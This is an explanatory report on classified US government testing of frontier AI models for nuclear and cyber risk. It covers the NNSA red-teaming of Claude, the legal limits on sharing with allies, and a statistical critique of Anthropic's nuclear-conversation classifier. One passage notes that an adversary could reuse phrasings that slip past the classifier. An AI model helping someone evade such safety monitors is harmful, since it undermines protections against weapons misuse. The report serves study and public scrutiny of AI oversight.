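# Classified US government testing of frontier AI models, and the access it denies to other governments

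## What classified testing is, and what it gives a home government

Classified testing of artificial intelligence means examining an AI model on premises, and with questions, that a government keeps secret. US national-security agencies test models that private companies have built for the general market, often before their release, to find out whether they could help someone build a nuclear weapon or break into a protected network. The agencies focus on frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time. American companies develop the strongest of these, so the US government is those companies' home government (the government of the country where a developer is based). All other governments, including US allies, are foreign governments.

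Several agencies share the work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, leads the testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the department's *AI* page. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and secures the government's classified systems, handles the cyber testing. The Commerce Department's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI also chairs Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), an interagency taskforce set up in November 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a separate organisation despite the similar name, has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

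Most AI testing needs no secrecy. Pre-deployment testing is any testing of a model before its developer releases it. In red-teaming, experts try to draw harmful output or behaviour from a model. Companies and their contractors routinely do both using public knowledge.

### Why some questions have to stay secret

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. A physicist who has read all the open literature can check whether a model's answer about weapon design agrees with it, but that doesn't show whether the answer would help anyone build a weapon. Some published claims may be wrong, and open sources may not discuss the obstacle that actually stops a bomb programme. A grader without the secret facts can therefore mistake a confident but wrong answer for a dangerous one, or overlook an unremarkable detail that solves the real problem.

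OpenAI made a similar statement in December 2024 in the system card for its o1 model, the technical report published with the model. It wrote that testing without classified information limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development. OpenAI still believed that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone make a nuclear or radiological weapon, but it based this only on unclassified questions and added that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Energy Department. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* says the company works with NNSA for a similar reason, because weapons information is so sensitive that a private company has trouble judging the risk by itself.

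The government can't avoid this problem by sending the company a list of questions. A good question tests the step where an amateur would fail, so a list of good questions would identify those steps, and the answer key would reveal even more. Even a score can reveal sensitive information, because a mark of "correct" confirms the answer to anyone who knows what the model said.

The same reasoning applies beyond bomb design. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, raises the possibility that AI could help malicious actors overcome the barriers to acquiring nuclear material or sabotaging a nuclear plant. To judge whether a model's plan for a theft would work, a tester has to know how the guards and locks work, and nobody wants that information in a public test set.

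The argument is somewhat weaker for cyber attacks, because much hacking knowledge is public and so are many demanding tests of it. An agency like the NSA can add knowledge of flaws and methods that outsiders lack, and of what hostile states can already do, but a test built on either would reveal it to anyone who saw the test. In chemistry and biology, secrecy also creates a diplomatic risk, because a government that secretly studies how to make a pathogen could appear to be developing a weapon, whatever its purpose. Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, told agencies to draw up a roadmap for classified tests in those fields and to include safeguards against the tests being mistaken for offensive weapons development.

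### The steps of a classified test

One passage in Biden's memorandum comes close to a public specification by listing what the Energy Department's capability for testing AI models for nuclear risks should include. Developers' accounts provide some of the missing details.

To be tested on secret material, a model must first be moved into a classified environment, meaning computers and premises that are approved to hold secret government information and open only to people with clearance. The memorandum called for "technical and legal tooling" to move models into such facilities quickly and securely. The legal part matters because a commercial model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are nearly the whole product, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A developer can place the model with a cloud company that runs computers for secret work, or on the government's own machines.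 Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon's cloud business for NNSA's top-secret tests of its Claude models, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA (2025) announced that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on a government machine, Los Alamos National Laboratory's Venado supercomputer, which is attached to a classified network. Los Alamos installed them for research, not testing, but the case shows that a company will let a weapons laboratory run a model that it otherwise keeps closed.

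Cleared experts then question the model, and the memorandum provides for two ways of doing it. Automated evaluations are fixed sets of questions with known answers, which a laboratory can rerun on each new model and should update regularly. An interface for human-led red-teaming lets a weapons specialist improvise and follow up on a half-right answer. The memorandum also calls for testing the model as it stands and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow body of material. Testing a fine-tuned model gives some idea of what a determined adversary could get out of it after working on it.

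The examiners then grade the answers, again using secret knowledge. They compare the answers with Restricted Data (secret information on nuclear weapons and materials) and with classified information about threats, meaning roughly what particular groups or states want and what they lack. They may rate a correct answer as low in danger if every likely adversary already knows it.

After classified testing, a developer receives findings with the secrets removed, so it may learn how concerned to be and what to block without learning why. Anthropic wrote in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect sensitive nuclear information. NNSA can also write material specifically to share with a developer. Anthropic says that, in the same partnership, NNSA produced a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, written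 at a classification level that the company's staff could receive.

Only the government sees the fuller account of the tests. Biden's memorandum required the Energy Department to finish an initial evaluation within 30 days of NNSA receiving the model at a suitable classification level. It also required a yearly assessment for the President, which would also judge whether the testing tools were adequate. In the 2025 system card, Anthropic wrote that it ran no nuclear evaluations internally and did not publish NNSA's results. Readers therefore learn that NNSA tests the models, but can't check how hard the tests were or how the model performed.

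An ordinary test over the internet differs from this at nearly every point.

| | Test through an online interface | Test in a classified environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the model runs | On servers the developer owns or rents | On computers approved for secret information |
| Who can read the questions | The tester and, unless the two agree otherwise, the developer | People with clearance and a need to know |
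| What the tester can alter | The questions, plus any settings the developer exposes | The questions and, if the facility holds the weights, the model itself |
| What surrounds the model | The filters and tools that the developer has switched on | Only what someone has installed inside |
| When testing can start | As soon as the developer opens an account | After transfer and security approval |

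The online test is quick, other people can repeat it, and the tester can use the product much as a customer would, with web search and the company's filters working. A copy in a sealed room may lack both, so its results are better evidence of what information the model contains than of what the public could extract from the finished service. A government that wants to know both has to run both kinds of test.

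### Who may enter the room

Three sets of rules keep foreign officials out, and they differ in how easily the US government can bend them.

A clearance is a government's finding that it can trust a person with secrets. Congress wrote the requirement into statute for nuclear secrets, which the law calls Restricted Data. Under the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* and the sections that follow it, nobody gets access until investigators have reported on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the responsible agency has determined that access will not endanger the common defence. Contractors must promise in writing to hold their own staff to the same rule, so a developer's engineers need clearances too. Employees of Defense Department agencies, including the NSA, may see Restricted Data only if their duties require it and the head of their agency certifies that they do. Executive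 Order 12968, which has governed access to classified information since 1995, also restricts eligibility to US citizens, apart from limited access for foreigners with special expertise whom an agency has compelling reasons to employ.

Allied officials normally get access to American secrets through their own government, which clears them and receives particular documents from the United States. A document marked NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", cannot be shared with foreign readers, whatever clearance they hold. One marked REL TO, followed by a list of countries, may go to the governments on the list. American officials choose these markings and can choose differently next time.

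Restricted Data is much less flexible. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created the present category, and the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry repeats the Act's definition: all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The category covers everything that fits this definition until the government removes it, which, under the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, requires a determination that publication would bring no undue risk to the common defence and security. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret". *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that any information that fits the definition qualifies, even if it did not come from the government or government research.

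Read literally, the definition could cover even a paragraph that a chatbot composes from public physics papers. A court might not accept this reading, but the government has planned for something like it. Biden's memorandum asked the Energy Department to identify, after its tests, what corrective action would prevent the unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data. If a model can produce such data, the transcript of a test may be secret even if every question in it was harmless, in which case foreign officials could not read it, just as they cannot read the answer key.

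### What the law allows for allies

The Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, lets the President share Restricted Data abroad for listed purposes, under a formal agreement with the other country. Civil cooperation, on reactors for instance, can never include data on the design or fabrication of weapons. Military allies and alliances may receive the data they need for defence plans, training, delivery systems, or evaluating what potential enemies could do with atomic weapons. In 1994 Congress also allowed sharing for the control of fissile material and the verification of treaties. Data meant to improve another country's own weapons may go only to a nation that has already made "substantial progress" in developing them, which excludes even a close ally if it has no weapons programme.

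Britain can, under the 1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement. The Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) calls it the most comprehensive such agreement the United States has with any country. It covers atomic weapons, naval nuclear propulsion and "nuclear threat reduction", which includes keeping nuclear materials from non-state actors and countering terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. The two governments have amended it ten times. The 2024 amendment removed the last provision that needed periodic renewal, so the whole agreement now runs indefinitely. For the UK government, its main purpose is to support the British nuclear deterrent. The government's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* calls it the basis for cooperation on keeping British nuclear weapons safe and reliable.

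The US-UK agreement on atomic cooperation does not mention AI, but its wording leaves room for testing AI models for nuclear weapons risks. The consolidated text, in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes*, opens with a warning about weapons technology spreading to states and "sub-State actors", and it lists support for threat reduction among the purposes for which the two sides exchange atomic information. A test of whether a chatbot could help terrorists build a nuclear bomb fits these terms fairly well, so American and British weapons scientists could probably compare questions and results without a new treaty.

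The country that owns the information would set the terms for sharing it. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' text, that country first decides whether sharing would serve its own defence without unreasonable risk. It may specify which categories of people can see the material. The recipient may not pass the material to a third country without authorisation and, with some exceptions, may use it only for defence planning, which includes judging what enemies could do. UK AISI is part of a civilian science ministry, so it could build American weapons data into its own tests only if Washington approved both who would see the data and how it would be used.

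Two further limits matter more for AI. First, the agreement covers only atomic information and related matters, so it doesn't help with tests of hacking or biological weapons. Secrets about those are shared, if at all, under other arrangements, which the agreement expressly leaves unchanged. Second, the agreement doesn't provide access to the model. The US government can share its own weapons data, but a commercial model belongs to its developer. Even if British officials had every secret question that NNSA has written, they could use them only on models that the developer chose to supply or already sold to the public.

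### Four advantages

A home government can be ahead of a foreign one in several ways, but only one is secret by nature. This is *secret knowledge to test with*, meaning the questions, the answer key and the expert who can tell a real shortcut from a false one. This advantage follows directly from classification, so no change of AI policy would give it to a country that may not see the underlying data. Britain, however, has its own nuclear secrets, with its own marking for them, and could write its own tests. It would then need an American company to install a model in a British secure facility. That is no harder, technically or under secrecy rules, than installing one at Los Alamos, so it depends on what the company wants and what Washington will permit.

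The second is *a reduced-safeguard model*, a version with some or all of its refusals and filters removed, which a developer supplies for testing. Testers want one because a refusal doesn't show how much the model knows. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from CAISI's parent agency, says that developers frequently provide such models to CAISI. Providing them doesn't require secrecy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions outside evaluators who test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. The developer decides who gets a reduced-safeguard model, but a government able to pressure the developer can also influence that decision. Secrecy matters only in the most extreme case, where a facility that holds the weights can fine-tune the model without the company watching.

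A home government can also get *an earlier look* at a model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, formally provides for this with covered frontier models, whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that, under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the federal government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners", the organisations chosen to receive it early. The 30-day limit applies to the government's lead over these partners, not over the public, so its lead over a foreign government that is not a trusted partner can be much longer. This early access comes entirely from policy. If anything, secrecy works against it, because moving a model into a classified environment uses up part of the lead, which gives the agencies a practical reason to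 ask for the model early.

The last thing a home government gets is *a say over who else may look*. A developer can show an unreleased model to whomever it likes unless its home government objects, which that government can do in ways no other can. Some are mild. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order involves the government in selecting early-access partners but creates no mandatory licence. Export controls are harsher. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that a June 2026 directive closed two Anthropic models to "any foreign national". This power comes from jurisdiction over the company and decisions about how to use that jurisdiction, not from classification, but classification makes the power harder to dispute. Under the order's text in the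 Federal Register (2026), the director of the NSA decides whether a model is a covered frontier model on the basis of a classified benchmark. The order provides for sharing the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". A foreign government that thinks the director has set the wrong threshold may never see the figures it would need to argue the point.

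## The first channel: nuclear weapons experts test Claude, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Energy Department to develop ways to test AI models for nuclear risk. Under the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), the department had 270 days, until late July 2024, to plan evaluation tools and testbeds for using them. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model could produce outputs that amount to nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or threats to nonproliferation, energy security or critical infrastructure. They also had to work on "near-term extrapolations" of existing systems, because a test that barely challenges today's model will be too easy for the next one. The department had to carry out the plan only as far as Congress had funded it, since an executive order can't provide money.

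The order allowed this work "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". This restriction matters because the Department of Energy also looks after the American arsenal. The department writes on its *AI* page that NNSA is exploring AI to speed up the development of nuclear weapons, from finding new materials to manufacturing. Someone skilled at getting design help from a model for a safety test could do the same for a weapons programme, and the order ruled out using the testing effort that way.

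Developers had separate duties under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over private industry for national defence. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk. Until Commerce set its own definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. A company had to tell the federal government about its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them from theft, and how the model performed in red-teaming. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

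These duties covered information and records, so no company had to hand over a model. Until NIST, the government's standards agency, issued guidance, an interim list set out which red-team results companies had to describe. It covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, but not nuclear risk. The Energy Department had orders to build nuclear tests but could not require a company to provide a model to run them on, so it needed a developer to volunteer.

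### Claude in a top-secret cloud

Anthropic volunteered before the department's plan was due. In its system cards, Anthropic dates the formal partnership with NNSA to February 2024. Axios reported in November 2024 that NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April, and Anthropic later gave April as the start of the partnership itself. Both dates could be right if the two sides needed the weeks in between to get the model into place.

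Anthropic, which used Amazon Web Services (AWS) for the tests, believed that no frontier model had run in a top-secret environment before. AWS has since helped the same agency set up a cloud for Secret and Restricted Data, which NNSA (2026) presented as a step in modernising its computing rather than as a place to test AI. Secret is a lower level than Top Secret, but a cloud approved for Restricted Data can hold the weapons information used to test a model's nuclear knowledge.

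The testers wanted to know whether someone could misuse Claude to develop a weapon. Wendin Smith, who ran NNSA's work on counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that the government needed to test AI's "ability to generate outputs that could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks". Her wording is very close to that of Biden's order, and her job suggests the main worry was terrorists and would-be nuclear states. Neither side told Axios what the testers found.

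NNSA tested these models after their release, so the pilot wasn't pre-deployment testing. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024, a month before the red-teaming began. The pilot, which ran until February 2025, then moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had launched in June 2024. Anything dangerous NNSA found would have been in a model that customers could already use. The pilot was still useful for working out how to run such tests, and what NNSA learned could shape the safeguards on later models.

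Anthropic learned little about the results beyond NNSA's high-level metrics and guidance. In 2024 it told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. By May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, its stated practice was not to publish the results of the nuclear evaluations.

The system card for Claude Opus 4 reports far more about biological weapons risk than about nuclear weapons risk. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. People with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would mean significant additional risk. These details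 allow readers to object that the groups were small or the thresholds arbitrary. The card covers nuclear weapons in one paragraph with no numbers, which leaves readers without comparable details to evaluate.

Anthropic has no nuclear evaluations of its own, so when it decides how strongly to protect a new model, it has to rely largely on NNSA's word for the nuclear part of the assessment. This puts it in a similar position to its readers, though it knows somewhat more than they do.

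In November 2024, Axios questioned whether such partnerships would survive the change of president. The NNSA partnership did. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had preceded the partnership, in January 2025, and a further order (Federal Register, 2025) directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. Anthropic still described the partnership in almost the same words in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. It probably helped that the partnership was voluntary, and so didn't depend on the reporting duties Trump had cancelled.

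### From a year of tests to a classifier

After about a year of red-teaming, NNSA's experts had a good idea of what a worrying conversation with Claude looked like. They couldn't simply tell Anthropic, because the reasons were secret, and they couldn't watch users' conversations, which Anthropic had promised to protect. So the two sides settled on a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic announced it in August 2025.

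The starting point was the list of risk indicators that NNSA had written for Anthropic's staff. These warning signs distinguish conversations that might concern weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's account of the work doesn't include the list, but such a list could be useful without revealing the underlying secrets. NNSA could, for example, flag two subjects that warrant a closer look when someone asks about them together, without explaining what a weapon designer would gain by combining them.

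Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then used the list to build a classifier that could judge conversations in real time. Because they could not test it on real conversations, NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, and an Anthropic spokesperson told the outlet that the company generated them to protect users' privacy. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic adjusted the system in response, and the two sides repeated the process.

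NNSA's expertise therefore went into the indicators, the example prompts and the checking, while the government kept the secret facts behind them. By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on some of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards.

### What the 96% figure means

Anthropic's headline figure of 96% accuracy combines the classifier's results on harmful and harmless prompts. According to Anthropic's technical account, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, so 96.2% of all its labels were right. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally said that the tool had labelled harmless conversations as harmful. The outlet corrected this, because the tool had instead labelled 5.2% of the harmful conversations as harmless.

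Anthropic doesn't say how many of the prompts were harmless, but its percentages imply a rough answer. Call the harmful share of the test set h. The classifier was right on 94.8% of the harmful prompts and on all the others, so

0.948h + (1 − h) = 0.962,

which gives h = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. If the set had about 300 prompts, roughly 220 were harmful and only about 80 were harmless. The classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

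The 220 harmful prompts are enough to estimate the detection rate fairly precisely. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate for prompts like these is probably between about 91% and 97%. The absence of false alarms is much weaker evidence, because a sample of only 80 harmless prompts could easily miss rare false alarms.

Statisticians have a shortcut for this, called the rule of three. If the classifier wrongly flags a fraction r of harmless conversations, the chance that it gets through n of them without a mistake is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so n clean results establish with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 80 prompts the limit is 3/80, or 3.75%. The test is therefore consistent with any false-alarm rate from zero to about one harmless conversation in 27.

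Whether this matters depends on how rare harmful conversations are. Suppose people have a million conversations with Claude on nuclear subjects, and 100 of them, or one in 10,000, are real attempts to get help with a weapon. (Both numbers are invented, and the real share could easily be smaller.) The classifier catches about 95 of the 100. The mix of real attempts and false alarms that a reviewer sees then depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate.

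| True false-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Chance that a flagged conversation is harmful | Harmless prompts needed, with no false alarms, to rule out a higher rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.75% | about 37,500 | about 1 in 400 | 80 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 1 in 12 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | about 1 in 2 | 30,000 |

In the worst case consistent with the test results, a reviewer would read about 400 flagged conversations to find one that mattered. Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions", but about 80 prompts are too few to support that claim. To show that at least half of the flags would be real in this example, Anthropic would have needed to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false flag.

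The calculation also assumes that the harmless prompts resemble what real users write, but Anthropic reports that they didn't fully. The synthetic prompts were clear examples of each kind, while real traffic was more complex. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. The final figures may also overstate the classifier's accuracy if Anthropic measured them on the same prompts it had used to refine the system, since a classifier usually does better on examples it was tuned on. Anthropic doesn't say whether it held back a separate set of prompts for the final test.

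False alarms do less damage when a flag only starts a review, as it did here. Anthropic passes flagged exchanges to a second step, which it calls hierarchical summarization, where several flagged conversations are examined together. This step correctly classified the conversations about the Middle East as harmless. In the example above, a second step that cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept every real flag would cut 37,500 false alarms to 375. About one in five of the remaining flags would then be real, which would be workable. But Anthropic hasn't given a clearance rate for the second step, so outsiders can't tell how close the real system comes to this.

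The only success that Anthropic describes in real use is that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of the company's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test, because nobody had written those prompts to suit the classifier. But employees who aren't trying to evade the classifier are easier to catch than a weapons programme that is trying to. Someone who finds a phrasing that gets past the classifier can keep using it, so the 5.2% miss rate could understate how often a careful adversary would succeed.

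### Whether chatbots add nuclear risk

Wired reported two objections to the project in October 2025: that the danger is unproven, and that outsiders can't check the result.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, has since lent some support to the first of these. After holding workshops on nuclear security in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, it concluded in January 2026 that it is "inherently difficult" to determine whether frontier AI could substantially increase nuclear risks. It considers the main obstacle for a malicious actor to be obtaining high-quality nuclear material rather than knowledge. The experts were most concerned about quantities of at least 2 kg of plutonium, or 5 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%. States keep such material behind several independent layers of protection. The Forum suggests that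 it may make more sense to concentrate on testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites than on the models.

This is a good argument about terrorists but a weaker one about governments. A state with reactors or enrichment plants may be able to make its own material but lack people who know how to turn it into a weapon. Anthropic's higher danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns whether a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. The Forum's workshops couldn't settle that question, because they were deliberately limited to the security of civilian sites and materials. The experts had warned at the outset that little progress was possible on weapons development without highly classified information.

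Another reply is that a model might help someone get the material. The Forum lists ways this could happen, such as piecing together a site's layout from scattered public data, refining a plan of attack, or writing messages that deceive the staff. If this is the more likely danger, the classifier may miss it, because a conversation about guard rotas, delivery lorries or an employee's debts needn't look like one about nuclear weapons. The Forum similarly says that harmful nuclear knowledge is hard to separate from general threats to infrastructure. Filters for cyber attacks and fraud might catch such a user sooner than a filter built to spot weapons development.

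The classifier could also be justified even if nobody has shown that the danger exists today. A nuclear explosion would be so destructive that a precaution with little downside could be worthwhile even if it is very unlikely to matter, and Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as "rare but high-stakes". How much the classifier burdens students and reactor engineers depends on its false-alarm rate, which is unknown. Models also keep improving, so evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet was harmless would do little to show that its successors are. In biology, where Anthropic does publish results, it wrote in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had largely saturated its automated tests for the higher danger level, and that the margin for ruling out that level was narrowing.

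No public evidence shows that a chatbot has given meaningful help towards a nuclear weapon. OpenAI judged from unclassified questions that o1 couldn't provide such help. NNSA took the possibility seriously enough to keep testing and write a list of indicators, but it could sensibly have done so without having observed the danger. It may well have much better evidence, in either direction, from its own tests.

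That is why the complaint about checking is harder to answer. Defenders can say, correctly, that publishing the test questions would defeat their purpose, and that NNSA, which doesn't sell Claude, checked the classifier's results. But NNSA's check covers the labels on the synthetic prompts, not the classifier's performance on real users, which Anthropic alone reported.

Several of the missing facts aren't nuclear secrets and wouldn't obviously help anyone build a bomb. Anthropic could say how many of its prompts were harmless, whether it used new ones for the final test, and how many flags on live traffic were upheld in the second review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that people shouldn't accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" when they could ask for verifiable evidence. Anthropic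 could provide some of that evidence for the nuclear classifier without NNSA declassifying anything. The Forum wants to develop shared tests for nuclear security that use no sensitive or classified information, which outsiders could in principle examine.

### What other developers did

Anthropic hoped the rest of the industry would copy the classifier. It promised to share its approach through the Forum, whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The public record doesn't show that any of them did. The Forum's January 2026 update mentions classifiers only as one safeguard developers could apply, and names no member that had adopted Anthropic's.

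The silence isn't strong evidence that nobody adopted the method, because a Frontier Model Forum member could have done so without announcing it. According to the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, the group works on shared threat models, evaluations and safeguards, but releases material only after experts have reviewed it, because publications can be hazardous. A member might also have needed its own relationship with NNSA, since Anthropic described the classifier as a blueprint for safeguards that a developer would build "in partnership with NNSA".

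Amazon's cloud business had helped to bring Claude to NNSA, but Amazon used a private company to test its own models. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) describes nuclear and radiological testing by Nemesys Insights, which started with human red-teaming on how people outside government might acquire or use radioactive and nuclear materials. Nemesys then graded the models' answers to set prompts and ran uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help. A contractor can do all of this without a top-secret cloud and can tell the developer everything it finds. But it can't check the answers against actual weapons information unless it has access to Restricted Data.

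OpenAI, by contrast, had models inside a weapons laboratory but no announced tests there. NNSA announced in August 2025, the same month as Anthropic's classifier, that OpenAI's reasoning models had been installed at Los Alamos. Scientists who use a model every day for weapons-related work will learn a good deal about its knowledge, but daily use isn't a systematic safety evaluation. The Energy Department says its own nuclear-related testing covers "frontier AI models". The plural may include other companies' models, but the department doesn't name any.

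### What the US government gained

This channel clearly gave the United States secret knowledge to test with, one of the four advantages a home government can have. NNSA could ask Claude questions that depended on weapons information and judge the answers against that information. It could then decide how much of what it had learned to pass on, as a few metrics, some guidance and a list of indicators.

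There's no good evidence that this testing gave the US government earlier access to Claude than other governments had. Foreign governments could buy access to both of the Claude models in the pilot while NNSA was testing them. Anthropic's later system cards say the evaluations continued but don't say whether NNSA finished them before each release. Anthropic also doesn't mention giving NNSA a model with reduced safeguards, though it gave one to the private experts who tested Claude Opus 4 for biological risk.

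The partnership gave NNSA no say over who else could examine Claude. Anthropic had joined voluntarily and could show its models to anyone. An ally with its own nuclear secrets, such as Britain, could have tested the same models in 2024 through an ordinary account. But it couldn't safely have included those secrets in its questions, because the questions would have gone to servers outside its control.

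## The October 2024 memorandum and the interagency taskforce

President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, six months after NNSA began testing Claude under its own arrangement with Anthropic. The memorandum made such testing a standing duty for several agencies and set out what each would test for. Biden had asked for it a year earlier in Executive Order 14110. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls it the most comprehensive statement of US national security policy on AI up to then. The memorandum is nearly 40 pages long, and most of its rules on testing are in section 3.3.

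Summaries of that section concentrated on the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute and often omitted or played down the agencies that run classified tests. CSIS listed the main safety provisions as instructions to the institute, including one to work with the NSA on classified cyber tests, but the memorandum assigned those tests to the NSA and required it to coordinate with the institute. *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* (McKenzie, 2024), a news article from the American Institute of Physics, covered the Energy Department's testing of AI models for nuclear risks but left out the NSA.

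### Who tests for what

The institute's tests were voluntary and unclassified. They covered cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems acting on their own, and could extend to matters such as privacy and discrimination. Nuclear risk was the only subject the institute could not lead on. The Energy Department led that testing even when it was unclassified, and the department's facilities had to be able to run both classified and unclassified tests.

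The memorandum assigned cyber testing to both the institute and the NSA's AI Security Center. The institute's work would be unclassified, while the center had to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of how far a misused model could speed up an attack. In biology and chemistry, the memorandum ordered only the institute to start testing models. Classified work in those fields would begin with a roadmap and a pilot project.

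The memorandum gave its deadlines in days. Counted from 24 October 2024, they fall on these dates:

| Responsible body | Task | Deadline | Who hears the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Institute | Voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 | The developers, the national security adviser and, as appropriate, other agencies |
| AI Safety Institute | Report on its findings, any fixes and the quality of its methods | 21 July 2025, then yearly | The President |
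| NSA | Ability to run classified cyber tests | 21 February 2025 | The institute, within 30 days of each test |
| Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | Ability to test for nuclear and radiological risk | 21 February 2025 | The institute, within 30 days of each test |
| Energy Department | First evaluations of a frontier model using that ability | 22 April 2025 | The institute, then the President in a yearly assessment from 21 July 2025 |
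| Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | Roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | 22 May 2025 | The national security adviser |
| Energy Department | Pilot project with facilities for those tests | 21 July 2025 | Nobody specified |

Under the memorandum's general reporting rules, the NSA described all its AI work in a report that the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence each attached to their own reports. The NSA did not have to write a separate report on its testing for the President.

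The Energy Department also had to prepare a way to move three kinds of models into its secure facilities: the government's own models, open-weight models (whose weights are widely available, usually because the developer has published them) and proprietary models. NNSA could install the first two without asking a company for them. For a proprietary model, the department could prepare the computers and contracts, but the memorandum gave it no power to demand the weights. The 30-day limit on evaluating a proprietary model didn't begin until the company sent the model.

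The October 2024 memorandum defined a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments, so outsiders could tell which models it meant. They can't do this under Executive Order 14409, because the threshold the NSA director applies is classified.

### What the "primary point of contact" could do

Section 3.3 made the institute the government's "primary point of contact" with private developers for voluntary testing of models before and after release. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), held the day before the memorandum was published and on condition that reporters not name the speakers, one official called the memorandum a "formal charter" for the institute.

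In this role, the institute would arrange tests. If any agency concluded that a model could do significant harm to public safety, the institute would also be the main channel for telling the developer and recommending what to do about it. A warning from a classified NSA test would therefore normally reach the company through a civilian office.

Other agencies also had to send the institute their test results within 30 days, but only as far as the rules on classified information allowed. For a test based on Restricted Data, that exception could cover nearly everything of interest, so institute staff without the right clearance might receive little more than the conclusion.

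The title didn't give the institute the power to make companies hand over a model, delay a release or follow its advice. The institute also couldn't give orders to the NSA or NNSA, which had to coordinate with it but ran their own tests.

The institute's role was primary but not exclusive. Any agency could evaluate a model itself, even before public release, to decide whether to buy it. Intelligence agencies could therefore get early access to a model without going through the institute. The institute's remit also excluded judging whether a model suited national security work. The memorandum created a separate group to coordinate AI policy for the government's national security systems, and Commerce wasn't among its eleven founding members.

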